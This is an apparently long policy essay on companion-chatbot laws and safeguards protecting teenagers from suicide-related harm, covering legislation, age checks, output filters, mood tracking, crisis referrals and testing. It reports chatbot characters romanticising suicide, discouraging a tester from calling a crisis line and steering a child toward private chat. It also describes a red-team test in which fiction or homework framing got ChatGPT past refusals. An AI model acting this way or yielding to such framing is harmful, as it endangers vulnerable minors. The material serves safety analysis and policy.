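In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish assisting a suicide but that its ban on "advising" or "encouraging" one was too broad. That statute protected people of all ages and covered general statements of opinion. A rule about messages that a company's software sends to a particular child is narrower, so it has a better chance of surviving a court challenge.

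Defenders of the chatbot laws also argue that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech, a question Judge Conway left open in Florida. They add that SB 243 has each company write its own protocol, which restricts expression less than a list of forbidden ideas would, and that a crisis referral adds information without removing any. These arguments strongly support the duty to respond to a suicidal user, but they give weaker support to any duty to stop characters from expressing despair.

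No company seems to have challenged a companion-chatbot law in court. The closest case concerns an Arkansas law that let parents sue social media platforms over content linked to a child's suicide or eating disorder. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, according to KTLO's *Judge temporarily blocks Arkansas Social Media Liability Law* (2025). He found that it "prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its plainly legitimate sweep", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). A chatbot company can't fully rely on that ruling, because the Arkansas law regulated platforms that host other people's posts.

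Courts disagree about such laws. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors' use of social media. In Masnick and Gellis's *netchoice*, Masnick accuses the judges of falling for a moral panic.

Required notices are being challenged in court as well. NetChoice, the trade group that won in Arkansas, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law requiring websites to display state-written warnings (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). Courts have usually been more tolerant of notices that state plain, undisputed facts, and "You are talking to AI" is one. SB 243 also requires companies to disclose that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors, which is closer to an opinion and so more open to legal challenge.

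The vagueness objection is that companies can't follow rules they can't understand. *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, recommends objective requirements for specific product features and a defence for companies that can show they complied in good faith. Vague terms are common in law, though, and "reasonable measures" lets a company adapt as the evidence improves. The objection is strongest against undefined phrases such as "suicidal ideation content". Lawmakers could fix much of this problem by exempting fiction that neither encourages suicide nor presents it as a solution.

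In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many bills copy age checks, content restrictions and bans that have not worked for social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls and industry standards, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork. States are converging on crisis referrals, but there is a patchwork of rules on what a character itself says, with Oregon, Washington and California each using a different test.

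### Congress, the White House and the Federal Trade Commission

The strictest proposal in Congress is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify ages. It would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages suicide. If a character expressed despair without encouraging suicide, only the rules on minors' access would apply.

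Rival bills take other approaches:

- The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, Bloomberg Law reports. It would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product.
- The SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June 2026, would set federal rules on children's safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
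- A bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

The House passed its own package of online safety measures for children by a wide margin on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee has advanced four competing proposals, some of them on chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. None of these bills appears to have become law. Any that are not enacted before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

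In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome rules. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that an executive order can't override a state statute the way an act of Congress can. The administration has also asked Congress to leave state child-safety rules on chatbots in place, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). SB 1119 clearly qualifies as such a rule, but SB 243 is more open to challenge because its suicide protocol also protects adults.

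The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 and ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test for and reduce harm to children. The commission uses such inquiries to gather information, not to accuse companies of breaking the law. It does not seem to have published any findings. Any it does publish could include internal test results that no outside researcher has seen.

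### Rules outside the United States

Under Australian industry codes that apply to companion chatbots from 9 March 2026, services must keep children away from sexual material and from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, by checking users' ages where the risk is high. Companies that ignore an order to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the codes, sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including the developers of Character.AI and Chai, requiring them to explain how they protect children.

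Whether Britain's Online Safety Act covers a persona chatbot depends on who made the character. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that if users create and share chatbots, the chatbots' output counts as user-generated content under the Act. Since 25 July 2025, services covered by the Act have had to protect children from such content if it encourages or promotes suicide. A character written by the company may fall outside the Act if it only talks to people privately. In the United States, by contrast, Section 230 is more likely to protect the company if a user wrote the character. The British government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would cover encouraging suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not a character's general gloom.

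Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age, in ways that distort their behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act has no specific rule on suicide, but a character that threatens self-harm to keep a child online could break this ban. A regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the likely harm. A duty to tell people they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

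China's rules are the most detailed. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, and a final version appears to have taken effect in July 2026. The draft barred these services from encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide, which would cover more despairing output than any of the American laws except perhaps Oregon's. If a user clearly stated an intention to die, the draft also required a human to take over the conversation and the company to notify a guardian or emergency contact. A human could judge whether a girl was speaking for herself or as the squire, but the company would need trained staff at all hours and would have to let them read private chats.

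## What should a developer do, and which safeguards work?

A developer has a moral duty to take reasonable steps to stop its characters from telling children that life is hopeless, even though nobody knows how many children such messages harm. No published trial seems to show that any safeguard on a persona app reduces suicidal thoughts. The best-supported safeguards are choosing a safer model, telling it that the user is a teenager, and deciding in advance how it will respond in a crisis. Age checks and alerts to parents have often failed in tests. Readers in the United States who find this subject distressing can call or text 988.

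### The moral case

A developer can foresee that a despairing character may hurt a child. The developer also controls how the character behaves and profits when the child grows attached, and the child is less able than an adult to protect herself. Anyone in that position ought to take reasonable precautions.

After two years of lawsuits and test chats, no developer can now claim to be surprised, but it is harder to say what Character.AI's founders could foresee in 2022. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, notes that both had been principal engineers on LaMDA, a Google chatbot model. In June 2022 another Google engineer publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, and the state alleges that Google then decided not to release it because of unresolved safety concerns. The complaint's chronology is inconsistent, because it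 says the founders left Google after that dispute but dates their company to 2021. Still, they released Character.AI three months after the dispute, so they had reason to know that even an engineer could mistake such software for a being with feelings. Knowing this isn't the same as foreseeing a suicide, but it makes a character's threat to hurt itself look plainly risky.

The best-supported premise is that a developer can control how its model responds to a teenager, even though it can't control what the teenager types. In experiments, small changes in training have greatly changed models' tone.

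Attachment brings in subscriptions and raises a company's value. Investors valued Character.AI at more than a billion dollars in March 2023 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). The business proved unsustainable, but its owners stood to gain from children coming back every night, so it was fair to expect them to pay to make those visits safer.

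Age matters because a 14-year-old may have little experience of low moods ending. She also can't see the character's definition or the goal the company trained its model to pursue. Most adults can't either, so they deserve some of the same protection.

Some of these premises matter more than others. A hobbyist running a free app would still owe a child some care if he could foresee the danger and prevent it. Profit and the user's age mainly increase how much care we can demand.

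Developers have a duty to check a chatbot's replies before sending them, even without proof that despair is contagious, because checking takes little effort. Banning all minors requires better evidence, because a ban would also deny access to children who were never in danger.

### Objections to the duty

Users write most of the characters, so they bear some of the blame. But the developer is still partly responsible, because it invites strangers to write for its audience.

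Another objection is that parents should supervise. Ambrose would rely more on parental controls, and most parents do know their child better than any software does. But they can only supervise what they can see. Character.AI's tool for parents showed which characters a child talked to and for how long, but not the conversations.

Sad stories are valuable too. A girl whose grandmother has died may get more from talking to a character who is a grieving widow than to one who is a cheerful innkeeper, and the developer's duty doesn't require removing the widow character.

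Developers should worry most about the objection that excluding minors may take support away from lonely teenagers. Some young Reddit users described characters as a comfort, and about 30 students credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts. If they are right, excluding minors does harm that a count of crisis referrals won't show. That is a good reason to close a service slowly and offer something in its place. Developers should still remove the characters' expressions of despair, since a character can keep a teenager company without agreeing that nothing will ever change.

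### Who is responsible for what

| Party | What it controls | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | General training and the first safety tests | Test the model in gloomy roles and give app operators the results |
| App operator | Choice of model, fine-tuning, memory, filters and who may join | Carry most of the duty, including checks on the character's replies |
| Character's author | The character definition | Avoid presenting suicide as an answer, and label dark themes |
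| App store | The age rating and often the age on a family account | Rate the app by what its characters say, and pass on users' age ranges |
| Parent | The child's device and the rules at home | Ask about the characters and act on warnings |

Responsibility is most easily neglected when one company makes the model and another operates the app. The maker tests the model as a polite assistant, the operator gives it a persona, such as a ghost, and each assumes the other has tested that persona. The operator should test the finished character, because only the operator has the complete system. A maker that knowingly supplies persona apps should also refuse to supply operators that won't do this testing.

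One party's failure doesn't reduce another's responsibility. If a parent ignores a warning, the operator's failure to check the knight's reply is no less serious.

Companies may not act on conscience alone, because one whose chatbot interrupts a romantic conversation to ask about suicide can lose users to a rival whose chatbot doesn't. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for writing the duty to act into law instead of trusting voluntary commitments.

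### Keeping minors out

If a developer could exclude every minor, no child would hear its personas express despair. Character.AI came closest to trying this when it closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the company planned to limit teenagers to two hours a day at first, then reduce the limit to zero over four weeks. According to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025), it planned to identify minors with its own software and an outside identity-checking service called Persona, then ask for a face scan or government ID if doubt remained.

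Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the ban, but the planned age checks immediately raised questions. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that users enter their own date of birth and can easily fake it. Harrison Dupré reports figures from attorneys general showing that minors hold about a tenth of Character.AI's American accounts. That share doesn't measure how many children evade the ban, because some may use only the features still open to them.

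The main substitute for chat is Stories. TechPlugged's *Character.ai launches Stories as it limits open ended chat* explains that a user picks two or three characters and a genre, chooses or generates a premise, and steers the plot by selecting branches. Barlow, in *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*, considers it a safe stand-in for the open-ended chat that teenagers want. The structure does help, because a teenager choosing between branches isn't confiding in a character. But Kentucky's Attorney General alleges that Stories has depicted explicit relationships and violence, and a generated plot could just as easily present death as a relief.

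Other ways of checking age have their own weaknesses. Software that estimates age from a face is often wrong by a few years, so it can spot most 11-year-olds but struggles to tell 17 from 18. Government ID is more exact, but it gives a sensitive document to a company that may later be sold. OpenAI predicts age from signals such as when people use ChatGPT and what they discuss. Testers for Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* registered accounts as adults and then told the chatbot they were 13. It acknowledged this, but over many days none of the accounts switched to the teenage version. (The institute is part of Common Sense Media.)

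Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, wants governments to require these checks, while Ambrose thinks they have already failed on social media. Age checks are worth having if they keep many children out. But the app treats any child who gets past them as an adult, so the adult version also has to be safe for a 14-year-old.

### What other companies allow

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, for users aged 13 to 17. Under OpenAI's rules for minors, the model should not suggest that it has feelings for the user, claim to be conscious, or enable first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it isn't graphic. These rules would restrict a knight character's courtship and fighting more than its expressions of despair, although OpenAI's general rules against encouraging self-harm would cover the most serious messages.

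The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same tests before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but it still talked like a friend when testers treated it as a person, and some protections got worse. OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, but it says they don't influence its findings.

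Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a version with parental controls. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* that Meta also agreed in August to limit how minors use its social networks, but those limits don't necessarily restrict the characters. Replika officially admits only adults, but in 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined its developer €5 million, partly for not checking users' ages.

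### Reviewing characters before publication

Soon after Sewell Setzer's mother sued in October 2024, the news site Futurism found many Character.AI characters devoted to suicide. Harrison Dupré recalls that their profiles often claimed expertise in prevention, but that the role-play romanticised suicide. One character discouraged the tester from contacting a crisis line and took offence when the tester wanted help from people.

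A reviewer who read only those profiles might have approved them. Someone has to talk to the character, posing both as a distressed user and as a cheerful one. No company can do that by hand for 100 million characters, but software could run short test chats with each new one. People could then examine any character that failed, became popular or had a definition that focused on death. An author can change a character after approval, so each edit would need a new test.

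No study seems to have compared this with removing characters after complaints. The argument for it is that a complaint usually arrives after a user has already read the message.

### Training and instructions

A developer can write pairs of replies for the same character and train the model to prefer the one that doesn't express despair. For example, a knight might be sad but leave room for hope in one reply, and call life pointless in the other. Training on only 280 pairs removed nearly all the frustration that Google's Gemma expressed over puzzles, but no one seems to have published the same experiment with a gloomy character. The training might make every character cheerful. It might also teach the model to avoid hopeless words while still agreeing with a hopeless user.

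Giving the chatbot written instructions is a cheaper safeguard, which Mock and colleagues tested on 18 general chatbots. A prompt based on OpenAI's rules for minors cut the failure rate on romantic and sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%. In other areas, many replies improved only enough to partly meet the standard. On emotional dependence, for example, the share of such replies rose from 42% to 67%. The prompt did not improve how chatbots responded to indirect signs of suicide risk.

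The choice of model could matter more than the prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time without the prompt, while Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6% of the time with it. Neither model was playing a character, so an operator would have to repeat the comparison with its own knight persona.

### Checking what the character says

A filter that checks only the user's messages will miss a knight persona telling a cheerful girl that life is pointless. The app also needs to check the chatbot's replies, but despairing ones are probably rare in ordinary chats, so false alarms are a serious problem.

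In this example, which uses invented figures, 500 of a million chatbot replies express despair. A filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 450 despairing replies and misses 50, but it also flags 9,995 harmless ones, so about 22 of every 23 alarms are false.

The table compares this filter with two alternatives. The strict filter catches 70% of despairing replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In the last row, a slower model rechecks every reply the sensitive filter flagged and confirms 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

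| Invented example | Despairing replies caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive filter | 450 | 50 | 9,995 | 4% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 150 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Sensitive filter with a second check | 428 | 72 | 500 | 46% |

If each user receives 50 replies a day, a million replies cover 20,000 days of use. The sensitive filter would raise a false alarm for the average user every two days, the strict filter every 20 days and the double check every 40. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second check would probably help less than this.

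The harm from a false alarm depends on what the app does next. If the app discards the line and drafts another, the girl loses nothing she would notice, and the sensitive filter is the best choice. If it stops the story every other day to ask about suicide, she may learn to ignore the question. No app should phone a parent based only on a filter whose alarms are wrong 22 times out of 23. People could review the alarms first, but at two minutes each, this would take about 348 hours per million replies for the sensitive filter's alarms, compared with 31 hours for the double-checked ones.

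A filter's alarms are also more likely to be correct where despairing replies are more common. If 5,000 in every million replies were despairing, as might happen in chats with users who have mentioned suicide, 31% of the sensitive filter's alarms would be correct. An app could therefore interrupt those chats more readily.

Filtering a message isn't enough if the character then continues the conversation. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes a chat in which Character.AI filtered part of an inappropriate exchange with a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. The character then tried to move the conversation to a private chat.

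### Following mood over weeks

To catch a knight who says one hopeless thing every night, the app could keep a running score:

score today = 0.8 × score yesterday + number of hopeless lines today

If the alarm went off at a score of 4 (an invented threshold), one hopeless line a night would trigger it on the eighth night. A single tragic scene with three such lines would not trigger it, and five days later the score would fall below 1. A separate score for the user's messages would help show whether the user or the chatbot began expressing hopelessness first.

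Software outside the role-play should keep these scores, because characters are poor judges of danger. In tests by Liao and colleagues, the three Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of chats with users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, compared with 17% to 28% when the user had a plan. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which did not count a chat as full recognition if the character missed even one message about a plan.

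Tracking a teenager's moods must never delay a response to an explicit message, because she may mention suicide on the first night she uses the chatbot. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received parental alerts from ChatGPT only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. They received none on more than a dozen new accounts where they openly discussed subjects such as suicidal thoughts and self-harm. A record of her moods is also highly sensitive, so the developer should keep it briefly and use it for nothing else.

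### Breaking character

Recognizing danger helps little unless the chatbot also plans how to respond. Mock and colleagues compared models' saved reasoning with their replies. The replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning did not identify the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not include every necessary step, and 14% when the plan was complete. The models may have planned best in the easiest cases, but the gap is wide enough to justify setting the steps in advance instead of leaving each character to improvise.

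The app should send the crisis message in its own plain voice rather than the character's, so that a character that takes offence at outside help can't talk the user out of seeking it in the same message.

Users can also talk a bot back into its role. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, set up four ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds and asked each 30 questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, Brinsa reports. When the first answer was safe, researchers kept trying for up to 20 minutes, often by saying the question was for homework or fiction, and the total rose to 98. OpenAI objected that the group doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products. The result doesn't show how often ordinary teenagers get harmful answers, but it's a bad sign for persona apps, where every chat is already fiction. Once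 a bot has broken character over a real crisis, it shouldn't return to the persona that evening just because the user says it was all part of the story.

### Handing over to a person

A bot can refer a distressed teenager to a crisis line, a parent or the company's staff. Each of these referrals can fail before anyone learns that the teenager is in distress. ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the Youth AI Safety Institute thought necessary, even after the teenage version launched.

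OpenAI's parental alerts begin with software that looks for signs of self-harm. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to warn the parent, who doesn't see the conversation. In the campaign group's test, the British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts had received nothing five days after the test ended. Four accounts are too few to give a success rate, but an unreliable alert can be worse than none if a parent who gets no warning assumes their child is safe.

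Warning a parent can also put a child at risk if the parent is part of the problem. The bot could ask her which adult she trusts and help her write a first message to that person. A button that opens a chat with a crisis-line counsellor would be better than a phone number alone, given the research on direct introductions to care. With her permission, the app could pass on a short summary so she doesn't have to explain everything again, and the bot could keep talking with her until the counsellor answers.

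### When the bot goes silent

A child who mentions suicide to a character may have told nobody else. If the company cuts her off because it fears a lawsuit, she could easily conclude that she did something wrong or that nobody can bear to hear it. During the campaign group's test, OpenAI temporarily paused the Irish account and warned the linked parent about the pause. A real 13-year-old who was alone would still have lost the conversation when she most needed it.

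An app can end the role-play and still stay in contact with the teenager. If it has to suspend her account, its last message should explain that she isn't in trouble, and crisis contacts should stay on the screen.

Permanently losing a character can also hurt. When Replika's developer removed erotic role-play in February 2023, adult users described grief, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention resources. Character.AI's four-week taper was gentler than a sudden ban, though no published study seems to have followed the teenagers who went through it.

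The company's bankruptcy could cause another sudden loss for teenagers, because minors' accounts will not transfer to the buyer. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), which announced the filing, pointed users to sources of support and told them how to export their data. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* promises uninterrupted access to characters and old chats for users whose accounts transfer. Unless the company makes other arrangements, teenagers could lose access to theirs overnight around the end of December. The company should warn them plainly in advance, give them a chance to save what they wrote and remind them where to find help. No character should beg them to stay or tell them that it's dying.

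### Testing before release

Before release, a developer can have a language model play teenagers and talk to its characters. Small companies can build on existing work. Liao and colleagues released their data and code for verified research use, and Mock and colleagues provided their scoring criteria and prompts but withheld the full scenarios, some of which involve dangerous requests. The Youth AI Safety Institute's approach of running identical prompts before and after a change is also worth copying because it can reveal protections that an update has weakened.

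Testers should decide beforehand which results will block a release. The institute requires a 95% pass rate on the most severe harms, but an app that just met that standard could still mishandle one crisis in 20.

Passing a test also doesn't prove that a character is safe. If a character never invites the user to die in 1,000 independent test chats, it could still do so in as many as 3 of every 1,000 real chats, or 3,000 in a million. This estimate comes from dividing 3 by the number of test chats, which gives a rough upper limit at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 test chats with no such invitation, and the simulated teenagers would have to behave like real ones.

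### Reporting what goes wrong

Because tests will miss some failures, users need an easy way to report a message to a person who can act on it the same day. The company should save the chat, find out whether other characters do the same thing and check on the user. It should also tell a regulator, and ideally other developers, about the failure without identifying the child.

In March 2025, Character.AI received a report alleging that a bot had told a user to die. The report became public 19 months later. With a shared reporting system, other companies could have looked for the same fault in spring 2025.

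Companies have a reason to report too few incidents, and totals rise when reporting gets easier, so a rising total doesn't prove that an app is becoming more dangerous. The number of despairing replies per million replies, estimated from a random sample that outsiders have checked, would be more useful to publish. Nobody has shown that incident reporting makes persona apps safer, but without it each company has to discover the same failures through its own young users.
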